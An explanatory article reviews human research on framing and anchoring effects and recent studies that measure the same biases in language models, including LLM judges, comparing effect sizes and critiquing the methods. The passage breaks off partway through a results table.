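# Framing effects in language models and what they mean for AI judges

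## What framing and anchoring are, and how they are measured

A framing effect occurs when different wordings of the same facts lead to different choices or judgements. Anchoring occurs when an estimate shifts towards a number seen just beforehand, even if that number is irrelevant to the question. Psychologists began studying both in people in the 1970s and 1980s. In the past few years, researchers have also looked for them in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly because these models now give advice and grade each other's work. These researchers took most of their materials and measures from the human experiments.

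### The disease problem

The standard example of framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked university students to imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. Program C would result in 400 deaths, while Program D had a one-third probability of resulting in no deaths and a two-thirds probability of resulting in 600.

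A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. The gamble saves 200 of the 600 people on average, so all four descriptions have the same expected outcome. Yet 72% of the first group chose the sure option, and only 22% of the second group did. The framing gap is the difference between those shares, 50 percentage points.

A person may reasonably accept or refuse a gamble with lives, but switching between the two because the wording changed breaks invariance, the rule that preferences should not depend on how someone describes the options. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, reported that the effect survives even when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. Respondents who saw their conflicting answers were typically puzzled. After rereading the problems, they still wanted to avoid the gamble in the lives-saved version and take it in the lives-lost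 version, but they also wanted to be consistent.

### How prospect theory explains the reversal

Kahneman and Tversky explained this with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The "saved" wording sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so every survivor counts as a gain. The "die" wording sets it at no deaths, so every death counts as a loss. Each additional life saved or lost also matters less than the one before, so the first 200 matter more than the last 200.

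Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put figures on the curve. They had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between money gambles and sure amounts, and fitted this function to each student's choices:

- for a gain of x, value = x^α
- for a loss of x, value = −λ · x^β

The median exponent was 0.88 for gains and for losses alike. The median λ, the loss-aversion multiplier, was 2.25, so a loss weighed a little more than twice as much as an equal gain. Carrying these figures over from dollars to lives is only an illustration, but the arithmetic makes the mechanism plain. Leave λ out for a moment and take the probabilities at face value:

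| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 | Sure option (larger gain) |
| Lives lost | 400^0.88 ≈ 195 | ⅔ × 600^0.88 ≈ 186 | Gamble (smaller loss) |

Putting λ back multiplies both figures in the bottom row by 2.25 without changing their order. Loss aversion therefore cancels out, and curvature alone produces the reversal. With an exponent of 1, the options would tie under both wordings. So a framing gap in this problem, in a person or a machine, isn't evidence of loss aversion.

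The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, because people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. With the median weighting parameters from 1992, a one-third chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.34, almost the same as its probability, while the weight of a two-thirds chance of a loss drops to about 0.56. This reduces the gamble's loss from 186 to about 157, compared with 195 for the sure loss. In this problem, weighting therefore makes gambling over losses considerably more attractive but barely increases caution over gains. The 1981 shares are consistent with this (78% gambled under loss wording, 72% played safe under gain wording), though with groups of this size a six-point difference could easily be chance.

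### How large the human effect is

Taken literally, prospect theory predicts that everyone will take the sure gain and gamble on the loss. About a quarter of the respondents in each group did otherwise, and *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) notes that the theory does not explain this error. Meta-analyses usually report the size of the framing effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation.

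Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of about 30,000 participants found d = 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended it in 2018, correcting for journals' tendency to publish only positive results, and found 0.52. The Many Labs project, which pooled every participating laboratory's results regardless of outcome, found 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found 0.61 on Cohen's h, a closely related measure that compares two proportions. The original 72% and 22% give an h of about 1.05, so the field's best-known result is unusually large.

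Percentages are easier to compare with results from models. In a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies with problems like the disease problem, 63% chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a framing gap of 22 points. DeKay and colleagues (2022), whose work Kühberger also reviews, varied the topic, stakes, probabilities and layout, and found an average gap of about 26 points. These gaps are a fairer human baseline than the 50 points of 1981. But the effect depends heavily on how researchers set up the task, ranging from 0.16 to 0.91 in the 2018 analysis.

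A gap between the two wordings is also a weaker finding than a reversal of the majority choice. Kühberger gives the example of an experiment in which 10 of 30 people choose the sure gain and 3 of 30 choose the sure loss. The gap is 23 percentage points, which matches the human average, but most people gamble under both wordings. The experiment therefore does not show the caution over gains that prospect theory predicts.

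### Four things that go by the name of framing

By the 1990s, the literature on positive and negative wording was confused. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) attributed the confusion to studies that used the word "framing" for different manipulations, and they separated risky-choice, attribute and goal framing. Their typology does not include question polarity, which matters for models that grade answers because a grader's instructions are often yes-or-no questions.

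| Type | What the wording changes | Shift to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Risky-choice framing | The outcomes of a sure option and a gamble, as gains or as losses | More choices of the sure option under gain wording |
| Attribute framing | One property of one thing: beef that is 80% lean or 20% fat | A better rating under the positive label |
| Goal framing | An appeal to act, through the benefits of acting or the costs of not acting | More persuasion from the costs, if loss aversion is at work |
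| Question polarity | Whether a question asks if a property is present or absent: "Is this answer correct?" or "Is it incorrect?" | None in the underlying judgement: "yes" to one version should become "no" to the other |

The human evidence is strongest for risky choices. For attribute framing, Kühberger knew of only one meta-analysis, which covered 25 studies on food and found an overall d of 0.47. The effect was large for attitudes (0.82) but close to zero for intentions (0.05). Older meta-analyses of goal framing found effects of around 0.10, and newer ones have mixed results. The wording of moral dilemmas matters about as much as the wording of gambles. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 109 articles with 49,564 participants and found d = 0.50 when separate groups read the two versions, along with signs of publication bias.

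Prospect theory's account of risk doesn't apply to the beef example, which contains no gamble. The usual explanation there is that a positive label evokes positive associations. Question polarity, meaning whether the question asks if an answer is correct or if it is incorrect, has no built-in direction of effect. A respondent who leans towards "yes" will call the same answer both correct and incorrect, and one who leans towards "no" will call it neither. The natural measure is the inconsistency rate, the share of items on which the respondent's two judgments contradict each other.

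Studies of language models often fail to distinguish these types. The "framing effect" test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) measures attribute framing. The model reads either a percentage or its complement, then rates something on a seven-point scale. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, point out that a 2024 study of GPT-3.5 by Suri and colleagues also tested attribute framing, not risky choice. A model could easily show one effect without the other, so a claim that a model "is susceptible to framing" means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

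Political scientists also use "framing" to mean stressing one side of an issue, such as presenting aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a spending problem. This usage falls outside the definition because the two descriptions convey different considerations, and someone can respond to them differently without being inconsistent.

### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

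The anchoring index turns this into a single figure, the difference between the two estimates divided by the difference between the two anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. On the wheel-of-fortune question, people's estimates moved a little over a third as far as the anchors.

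The index depends on which anchors the experimenter picks, which is a weakness. An anchor of 65 is extreme for some quantities and plausible for others. To make different questions comparable, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, collected estimates from a calibration group that saw no anchor, then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. Comparison with a group that saw no anchor can also show whether the high or the low anchor shifted estimates more. Malberg and colleagues similarly compare a model's answers with and without an anchor. Their design has no high-low pair, so it does not yield an anchoring index.

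People can also produce an anchor themselves. In another experiment in the 1974 paper, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product whose correct value is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. Both groups seem to have multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

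Across the literature, anchoring effects are larger than framing effects. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 1,280 comparisons between high and low anchors, reports an average effect of 0.825 (Hedges' g, a measure similar to Cohen's d). The effect stays large after correction for publication bias. It shrinks or disappears for incidental anchors, which are numbers that people see but don't have to compare with the quantity they are estimating.

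### Language models, judges and reward models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. It produces text by picking one, adding it to the end and repeating the process. In pretraining, developers adjust the network until it predicts the next word well across a very large amount of text, most of it written by people. Instruction tuning continues the training on examples of instructions and good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind of response people prefer. Malberg and colleagues think human biases probably enter the model through this training, since the text, instructions and preferences all come from people.

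Conversational models, tuned for chat, answer more or less directly. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length first.

An LLM judge is a language model used to score, classify or compare outputs, usually those of other models. Its verdict is generated text, so the wording of the question can affect it. A reward model, which is used in training, gives each response a numerical score. Developers train it on records of which responses people preferred, using a formula that links the difference between two responses' scores to the chance that one is preferred over the other. They then use the scores to train another model, which can pick up the reward model's quirks.

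*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the biases of judges, such as favouring longer answers, from cognitive biases adapted from psychology, such as anchoring. The distinction is useful, but the categories overlap, because a judge whose score drifts towards a number in its prompt fits both.

Applying the human measures to a model takes some care, because the 72% reported in 1981 was a share of people, and a single model has no population to sample. Chandramouli and Gernand gave each model each version of a scenario 30 times under each condition, in new conversations with some randomness in the output, and counted the answers. They note that the resulting error bars mainly reflect variation between runs on the same prompts. The error bars therefore give little idea of how the model would respond to new scenarios. Huang and colleagues instead used the setting that makes a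 model's answers as repeatable as possible. With that setting, a meaningful percentage has to come from many different prompts.

### What "human-like" could mean

When researchers call a model's bias human-like, they may mean several things. The weakest claim is that the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's. For example, it picks the sure option more often under gain wording, or gives a higher estimate after a higher anchor. A model that reacted to wording arbitrarily would have about a 50% chance of matching the human direction on any one problem, so even this claim needs to be tested on a fair number of scenarios.

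Claiming that a model matches people in the size of its framing effect is stronger than claiming that it matches in direction, and the result depends on which human data are used for comparison. A model with a 50-point framing gap resembles the students in the 1981 study but is about twice as sensitive to framing as people in the pooled studies. A model that always chose the sure gain and never the sure loss would have a 100-point gap in the same direction as people, but larger than that of any human sample in the meta-analyses.

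A model's framing effect might also appear and disappear under the same conditions as people's. In people, the effect on risky choices depends on details that look trivial. "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, and when Druckman (2001) described the sure option by both its survivors and its deaths, the effect vanished. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, a study of 81 variants of the problem, starts from the finding that the effect can grow, vanish or reverse depending on which half of each outcome the text mentions. If a model still showed the effect when the text mentioned both halves, it would differ from people in a way that the original disease problem can't reveal. For anchoring, the comparable test is whether the effect fades when the number is only incidental.

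The most demanding sense is a shared cause, but the cause of framing effects in people is still unsettled. Kühberger describes a 2023 study by Huizenga and colleagues that tested formal models of framing against each other and found that most people fitted a hybrid. On a rival view, the choice of wording itself carries information. The cause in language models is even less settled. The same percentages could come from something like a curved value function inside the network, or from training text in which the disease problem and its usual answers appear many times, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

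## Gain and loss wording in choices: models beside people

The first framing experiments on language models used well-known problems from psychology. Chandramouli and Gernand report that Binz and Schulz tried classic scenarios on OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2023 and found a framing effect. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), three chat models read a version of the disease problem. Each picked one programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved and the other when they were described as deaths, and gave a long but incorrect explanation for its choice. When the researchers retested one of the three, Google's Bard, in August 2023, the updated model answered both versions consistently. Suri and colleagues' 2024 study of GPT-3.5 tested attribute framing, not choices between gambles.

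This early work established at most the direction of the effect. It relied on a few famous problems, which may have been in the models' training data, and Bard's change shows how quickly a finding about a commercial model can become outdated.

### Six models and four scenarios

Chandramouli and Gernand ran a much larger test of risky-choice framing in November 2026, collecting 11,519 choices from six models. Their four scenarios put at risk 600 people in a disease outbreak, $600,000 in a reserve fund, 600 pieces of municipal equipment in a storm, and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. In each scenario, the model chooses between a sure option that saves a third of what is at risk and a gamble that saves either all of it or none.

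In the outbreak and storm scenarios, the gamble has a 1-in-3 chance of success, so both options have the same expected outcome. The other two scenarios give only a range for that chance, 10% to 50%, so the gamble could be better or worse than the sure option. The difference in choices between the two wordings of a scenario still measures framing, because both wordings give the same range.

The original set described the outbreak and the fund as gains, and the storm and the wildfire as losses. The effect of wording could not be separated from the effect of topic, because a model might be more cautious with lives than with equipment. So the researchers wrote a mirrored version of each scenario with the same facts in the opposite wording, for example replacing "200 people are saved for certain" with "400 people will die for certain". Their main comparison gives every topic equal weight under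 both wordings, with 120 runs per wording for each model and condition.

They also varied how much a model could read before choosing. Each scenario came with seven one-line cards about the two options, covering cost, benefits, timing, reliability, worst case, side effects and who is affected. In some runs the model saw no cards. In others it picked up to two, three or four cards by name, read them, and then answered with a single letter.

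| Model | Sure option chosen with no cards (gain / loss wording) | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

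Gaps are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

With no cards, all six models shifted in the same direction as people. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash had a shift close to the 22 to 26 points typical of people in pooled studies. Four models shifted more than the 50 points found among the 1981 students.

A large gap between the wordings did not always mean a reversal. Four models switched from mostly taking the sure option for gains to mostly gambling for losses, while GPT-4o and Gemini mostly took the sure option under both wordings, though less often for losses. In the 1999 meta-analysis, 63% of people took the sure gain, compared with 83% to 100% of the time for these models, so nearly all the variation between the models came from their choices about losses.

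The exact phrasing also mattered. The researchers wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the same numbers and gain or loss wording. The no-card gap varied by 7 to 50 points across the three versions, depending on the model. At the upper end, rephrasing that should not have mattered moved the result by as much as the whole effect in the 1981 experiment.

### What changed when models could read more

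Before the main runs, Chandramouli and Gernand decided to treat a gap as small enough to ignore only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 gaps measured with cards, 17 were smaller than the same model's no-card gap, but only two met that standard: GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two. Qwen3's gap grew again with more cards, and GPT-4o-mini's final gap was larger than its no-card gap.

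The design can't show whether information weakens framing in most models, because the format of the conversation changed along with the information. A model with no cards answered in one step, while a model with cards first chose them and then answered. The cards also lean heavily towards the sure option. The gamble takes effect later, has more side effects and exposes more people to failure, and only the benefits card mentions an advantage. With three or four cards, every model opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs. A model could therefore move to the sure option because it had read reasons to choose it, and still be just as sensitive to wording.

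A model that opens both the benefits card and the worst-case card sees both wordings, because the first describes what each option keeps and the second describes what it loses. Druckman found that the framing effect vanished when people were given both halves of the sure outcome. Another possibility, then, is that seeing both wordings removed the effect here. A test with balanced cards would be needed to find out.

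None of these explanations fits GPT-4o-mini. Under loss wording, it chose the sure option in 60% of runs with a two-card limit but only 34% with a four-card limit, although the extra cards mostly gave reasons not to gamble. It opened the benefits card more often at the higher limit (86% of runs, up from 41%), but GPT-4.1 increased its use of that card even more, from 12% to 82%, and did not gamble more.

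In the mirrored scenarios, almost all of the remaining gap with cards for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak described in deaths. They chose the sure option in 73% and 66% of runs of that scenario, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. Without the outbreak, GPT-4.1's gap with cards was 0 to 1 point and GPT-4o's was 1 to 3. The cause may be the scenario's resemblance to the textbook disease problem, or its mention of people dying. No single scenario accounted for almost all of the gap for Llama 4 Maverick or GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini gambled most often in the reserve fund scenario, where no lives were at stake.

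### Why the student comparison is weak

In October 2026, 198 students at Penn State answered the four original scenarios with the same cards available. When they had opened at most one card, they chose the sure option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. This 19-point difference is close to the human average. The difference was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after four, and neither was clearly different from zero.

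Every student saw the outbreak and the fund first, always as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, always as losses. No student saw the mirrored versions, so what looks like a human version of the card effect could instead come from students caring more about lives than about municipal equipment, or growing tired by the third scenario. They do seem to have lost interest, since they opened all four cards in 54% of the gain decisions and 34% of the later loss decisions.

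Students also decided for themselves how much to read, so those who opened four cards may already have been more careful people. The cards favoured the sure option for them as well. Under loss wording, 49% of students who had read little chose that option, compared with 70% of those who had read two or three cards and 61% of those who had read four. The content of the cards could explain this increase without any change in framing. Students read each card before deciding whether to open another, while the models named all their cards in advance.

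If we ignore the cards, the published counts give 67% sure choices under gain wording and 56% under loss wording, a difference of 11 points. Chandramouli and Gernand decline to compare the sizes of the student and model effects, and the pooled human studies remain the better basis for comparison.

### When wins become losses

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States, and compared both with a theoretical agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. The models included frontier systems such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as well as smaller open models at several stages of training. The experiment centred on three pairs of options. One pair offered an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a sure 3,500. The loss version kept the numbers but replaced winning with losing. The researchers put each question to a model ten times,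 and varied the order of the options and whether they asked for an explanation.

Ge and colleagues call this gain and loss framing, but it isn't a framing effect in the sense of a change caused by wording alone. "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome for 600 people, while winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes. A sensible chooser should react to the difference. The gamble on wins is worth 4,000 on average, so someone maximising expected payoff takes it over a sure 3,500. The gamble on losses costs 4,000 on average, so the same person accepts the sure loss of 3,500. Their formula for frame consistency reflects this expected switch:

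frame consistency = 1 − the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p(gain) is the share of answers that pick a given option when the numbers are wins, and p(loss) is the share that pick the same option when they are losses. A score of 1 means that the preference flips exactly. Working through a few patterns for the 5,000 and 3,500 pair shows what the score can't distinguish:

| Pattern of answers | Picks the sure win | Picks the sure loss | Score |
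|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected payoff | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Plays safe with wins, gambles on losses | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure option | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The second row shows the pattern that prospect theory predicts for people. In the 1981 disease results, 72% chose the sure option under one wording and 22% under the other. The formula gives these results a score of 0.94, although they are the standard example of inconsistency.

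Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models were consistent on this measure and conversational models were not. People were much closer to the reasoning models, which the researchers call surprising. On this definition of framing, people were therefore less swayed by it than conversational models were. But a population divided over each question will tend to score well whatever the reason for the division, because shares near 50% satisfy the formula. When the researchers fitted a version of prospect theory to the human answers about explicit losses, the best fit had people choosing almost at random, though the estimate was very uncertain. The high human score is therefore compatible with people reacting strongly to rewording in the disease problem.

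The conversational models' low scores may also partly reflect the order of the options, which strongly influenced these models. A model that always picked the first option would score 0 on frame consistency even though wins and losses had no effect on its choices.

The division between reasoning and conversational models is better supported, because it appears across the whole pattern of choices. Ge and colleagues correlated the models' answers across all versions of the questions. Among frontier models, the correlations were above 0.8 within each group and typically 0.6 or lower between the groups. Reasoning models correlated with the payoff-maximising agent at 0.86 to 1, and conversational models at less than 0.5. Comparisons of paired open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

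Neither group's answers closely matched people's. Among the frontier models, Claude Haiku 4.5, in the conversational group, had the highest correlation with the human answers, at 0.42. Human answers correlated only weakly with expected payoff (0.14), probably because the researchers had picked questions on which people tend to depart from it. That selection makes the contrast between people and reasoning models sharper than it would be on an ordinary set of gambles.

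Chandramouli and Gernand cite this study as evidence that reasoning models are largely insensitive to gain and loss framing, and they left such models out of their own experiment. The inference goes a little too far. In Ge's questions, one option always had the better expected payoff, even if only slightly, so a model could choose by doing the arithmetic. In the disease problem, the options have the same expected outcome, so arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either, and wording could still affect the choice.

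The "DH gap" of the title is the difference between choosing from a description and choosing from a history. Models read either stated probabilities or lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from the same gambles. With histories, every frontier model moved towards the human pattern and away from expected payoff, with large shifts in the conversational ones. People came closer to maximising expected payoff when given histories, so some of the increased similarity is due to the change in people. A single figure for how human-like a model's choices are therefore depends on how the experimenter presents the gamble.

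### Framing after a demanding conversation

If framing effects in people depend on their state of mind, a model that imitates people well should reproduce that dependence. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested this with 1,648 people, who chatted with a bot before making a decision. Some answered simple yes-or-no questions on topics such as their taste in music. Others had to compare performers whose fees and ratings depended on one another, and remember the details. Of the participants, 548 took part in the framing test and 1,100 in tests of status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are.

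The risky-choice problem described 100 people trapped in a tunnel. One plan would save 25 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 100. After the simple conversation, the framing effect among participants was weak and not statistically significant, with a Cohen's h of 0.21. After the demanding conversation, h was 0.73. Only 177 people answered this problem, divided among four groups, so both figures are rough.

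The models then played the participants. Each model received a participant's age, sex, employment status and similar details, along with the transcript of the conversation, and made the decision. With the plainest instructions, GPT-4.1 had an effect of 1.77 after simple conversations and 2.45 after demanding ones. The effect had the same direction as in people and also grew with the difficulty of the conversation, but it was much larger. If the shares lie symmetrically around 50%, an h of 0.73 means about 68% against 32%, and an h of 2.45 means about 97% against 3%.

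Oddly, the effect shrank when Pilli and Nallur told GPT-4.1 to behave like a human who is highly susceptible to cognitive biases. It fell to 0.69 and 0.81, much nearer the human size after a demanding conversation, but the two conditions now hardly differed. The same instruction produced biases in other problems where people had shown none. It is hard to see how this behavior could model the effect of mental effort on human choices.

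GPT-4.1 matches people less well on the other two framing problems. For attribute framing, the researchers described the distance to a restaurant in miles or in minutes. People showed no reliable effect, while GPT-4.1 showed a clear one after the simple conversation. For goal framing, the researchers added a message about sustainability to a choice between public transport and driving. The message supplies information as well as changing the wording. People's response rose from 0.23 to 0.57 after a demanding conversation, while GPT-4.1's started at 2.22 and fell slightly.

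A model that matched the direction of a group effect also could not necessarily predict what individuals would choose. GPT-4.1 correctly guessed the participant's choice in the tunnel problem about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Replacing the participants' side of the conversation with random text barely changed the accuracy of its predictions across the study. Its predictions seem to have depended on the type of conversation and very little on what the participant said.

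### Reviews, delayed rewards and votes

Researchers have also used the word "framing" for several tasks other than gambles. The largest direct comparison with people uses WildFrame, a set of 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) had GPT-4 add a clause of the opposite tone to each statement. Five people and eleven models then judged whether the result was positive or negative overall.

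All eleven models' judgements correlated with the human ones at 0.52 or more, with GPT-3.5 the lowest and the newer GPT-5-mini at 0.61. People and every model except GPT-4o changed their verdict more often when a positive clause followed a complaint than when a negative clause followed praise. The models' verdicts also shifted in the same direction as people's, and the size of the shift matched moderately well.

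"I love it! But it's too expensive" contains a fact that "I love it!" does not, so WildFrame measures how readers weigh mixed evidence. This is closer to what political scientists mean by framing than to attribute framing. When the human judges unanimously judged a statement like this one positive, GPT-5-mini sometimes judged it negative.

In a side experiment closer to framing in the strict sense, Lior and colleagues rephrased the added clauses while keeping the facts the same. The models kept their positive or negative verdict in just over 70% of cases and switched to neutral or the opposite verdict in the rest. Some of those statements were borderline, and there is no human figure for the same rewording, so it is unclear whether people would have been more consistent.

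*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* examines choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Models showed three effects also found in people. They were more patient when the amounts were larger (the magnitude effect), treated delayed losses differently from delayed gains (the sign effect), and changed their choices when the text spelled out the zero that each option implies, as in "$5 today and $0 next month" (the hidden-zero effect). Only the hidden-zero effect is strictly a framing effect, because the other two change the amounts or turn gains into losses.

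The models' choices shifted in the same direction as people's on all three effects, but the models discounted delayed rewards differently. People discount roughly hyperbolically, so a reward loses value quickly over the first days of delay and more slowly after that. The models discounted exponentially, by the same proportion for each unit of time. They also lacked the decimal effect, in which people become more patient when the amounts are not round numbers.

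*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses a voting task in which everyone alive must choose A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die unless enough others also choose B. One version states directly that choosing A means survival. The other describes what happens to the group and adds that if more than half choose B, "everyone will survive". The two versions are equivalent except in an exact tie.

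All eight model families chose B more often under the group wording. The increase ranged from 18 percentage points for Grok, which was not statistically significant, to 90 points for Claude. Claude models chose B in 3 of 40 runs under the first wording and 39 of 40 under the group wording. GPT models went from 2% to 67%.

These are among the largest wording effects in the literature on models, but they don't belong to any of the four types of framing described earlier, because neither version describes a gain where the other describes a loss. Only the group version leaves readers to work out that A is always safe, so some of the shift could come from models failing to do so. Wang and Zhang ran no human group, so neither the direction nor the size of the effects can be compared with people's responses. They suggest that working in isolation makes framing effects stronger in models, but all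 their models worked in isolation, so the experiment can't test that.

### The limits of choice experiments

Most of these experiments collected thousands of answers on very few problems. Chandramouli and Gernand used four topics, Ge and colleagues three pairs of gambles, and Wang and Zhang a single vote. GPT-4.1 showed a substantial framing effect on the outbreak problem when tested with cards, but almost none on the other three, so a study's result could have depended on which of these problems it used.

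A model's percentages come from randomness in how it picks words, which developers and users control through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each word with the probability it has calculated, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one.

The framing gap depends on the temperature setting. Suppose Gemini's averages of 97% and 70%, measured at a temperature of 1, held in every scenario. At a temperature of 0 it would choose the sure option every time under both wordings, and its gap of 27 points would disappear. On the same assumption, Llama 4 Maverick's 84% and 5% would become 100% and 0%, and its gap would grow from 79 points to 100, although neither model had changed. Pilli and Nallur used a temperature of 0, which may explain part of the very large effects they found. Comparisons between models and people are more reliable for the direction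 of the effect than for its size, because no temperature setting corresponds to a human population.

A ceiling effect also complicates the card results. All six models chose the sure option 96% to 100% of the time under gain wording, so that share had almost no room to rise. Anything that pushed a model towards the sure option could therefore raise that share only under loss wording, which would shrink the gap.

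Comparing odds, the chance of a sure choice divided by the chance of a gamble, avoids this problem because odds keep changing even when percentages are close to 100. Over all versions of the scenarios, Gemini's gap between gain and loss wording fell from 30 percentage points with no cards to 8 with four. In Chandramouli and Gernand's statistical model, however, loss wording cut Gemini's odds of a sure choice to about an eighth of those under gain wording in both conditions, so its sensitivity to wording, measured in odds, had not changed.

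## Anchoring and wider tests of many biases

The choice experiments rely on a few well-known problems. Anchoring is easier to test widely, because any question with a numerical answer will do. In the full design, a model answers each question with no anchor, after a low number and after a high number. Researchers calculate the anchoring index from the two anchored answers. With open models, they can read the probability the model gives to each possible answer instead of sampling answers.

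### A forecast worked through

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 forecasting questions that Yasseri and Reher had already used with human players of an online prediction game. Each model answered every version of each question 30 times.

One question asks for the temperature in Ottawa at 1 pm on the weekend of a beer festival. In every version, the model reads that it was 68°F at the same time last Sunday. One version adds that Tom, a player of the game, predicts 60°F, and another adds that Sally predicts 76°F. The results that match this question show GPT-4 answering 68 when it saw neither prediction. When it saw one and reasoned step by step, its average answers were 60.9 after the low prediction and 75.7 after the high one. With averages in place of medians, the index is:

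(75.7 − 60.9) / (76 − 60) = 14.8 / 16 ≈ 0.93

GPT-4 therefore moved almost the whole way to whichever prediction it saw. Without step-by-step reasoning the gap was 12.7 degrees, an index of 0.79.

The unanchored answer of 68 is last Sunday's temperature, so even the control version contains a number that the model can copy. Moving some way towards Tom's forecast isn't obviously a mistake, because a prediction is information, even though nothing suggests that Tom knows more than anyone else. Adopting his forecast almost completely, whether it is high or low, is harder to defend.

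Over the whole set, GPT-4's index averaged about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for the human players. On the 12 questions where the anchors were players' predictions, GPT-4's answers moved by about 0.88 of the distance between the anchors, but they usually moved much less when the anchors were facts, such as a share's lowest and highest price the week before.

Lou and Sun found only 11 cases out of 162 in which the answers moved in the opposite direction to the anchors. Nine of the 11 came from GPT-3.5, and Lou and Sun conclude that anchoring is weaker in that model. But GPT-3.5's answers were less consistent, and sometimes the anchors moved them more than they moved the other models' answers. On one question with anchors 51 units apart, GPT-3.5's answers moved by 24 units, GPT-4o's by 4 and GPT-4's by less than 1.

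In another eight questions, the background fact had little to do with the answer. For example, the model had to predict how many upvotes a Reddit post would get after reading how many subscribers the forum had. Answers moved towards the anchors in only 9 of 24 cases, which Lou and Sun describe as a lack of anchoring by irrelevant hints. But in the example they print, the anchors were the lowest and highest upvote counts of recent posts, which are useful for the prediction, so the experiment doesn't show that models ignore irrelevant anchors.

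### How common anchoring is

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested anchoring with plainly irrelevant numbers. They built a set of 100 questions that models were unlikely to have memorised. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, drafted candidate questions, and people selected and checked them.

Sixty of the questions used the two-step procedure from human research. For instance, the model first answers whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and then estimates the number. In the other 40, an unrelated statement comes before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. Eleven models answered each version 100 times, except for one expensive model, which answered 30 times.

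Huang, Bie and colleagues counted a two-step question as anchored if the high and low groups differed significantly and the index exceeded 0.4, the lower end of the range they cite for people. For questions with an irrelevant number, they required a significant change and an average difference of more than 20% from the unanchored answers. By these rules, 22% to 60.5% of questions were anchored, depending on the model. The table shows eight of the eleven models.

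| Model | Index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Questions anchored by an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
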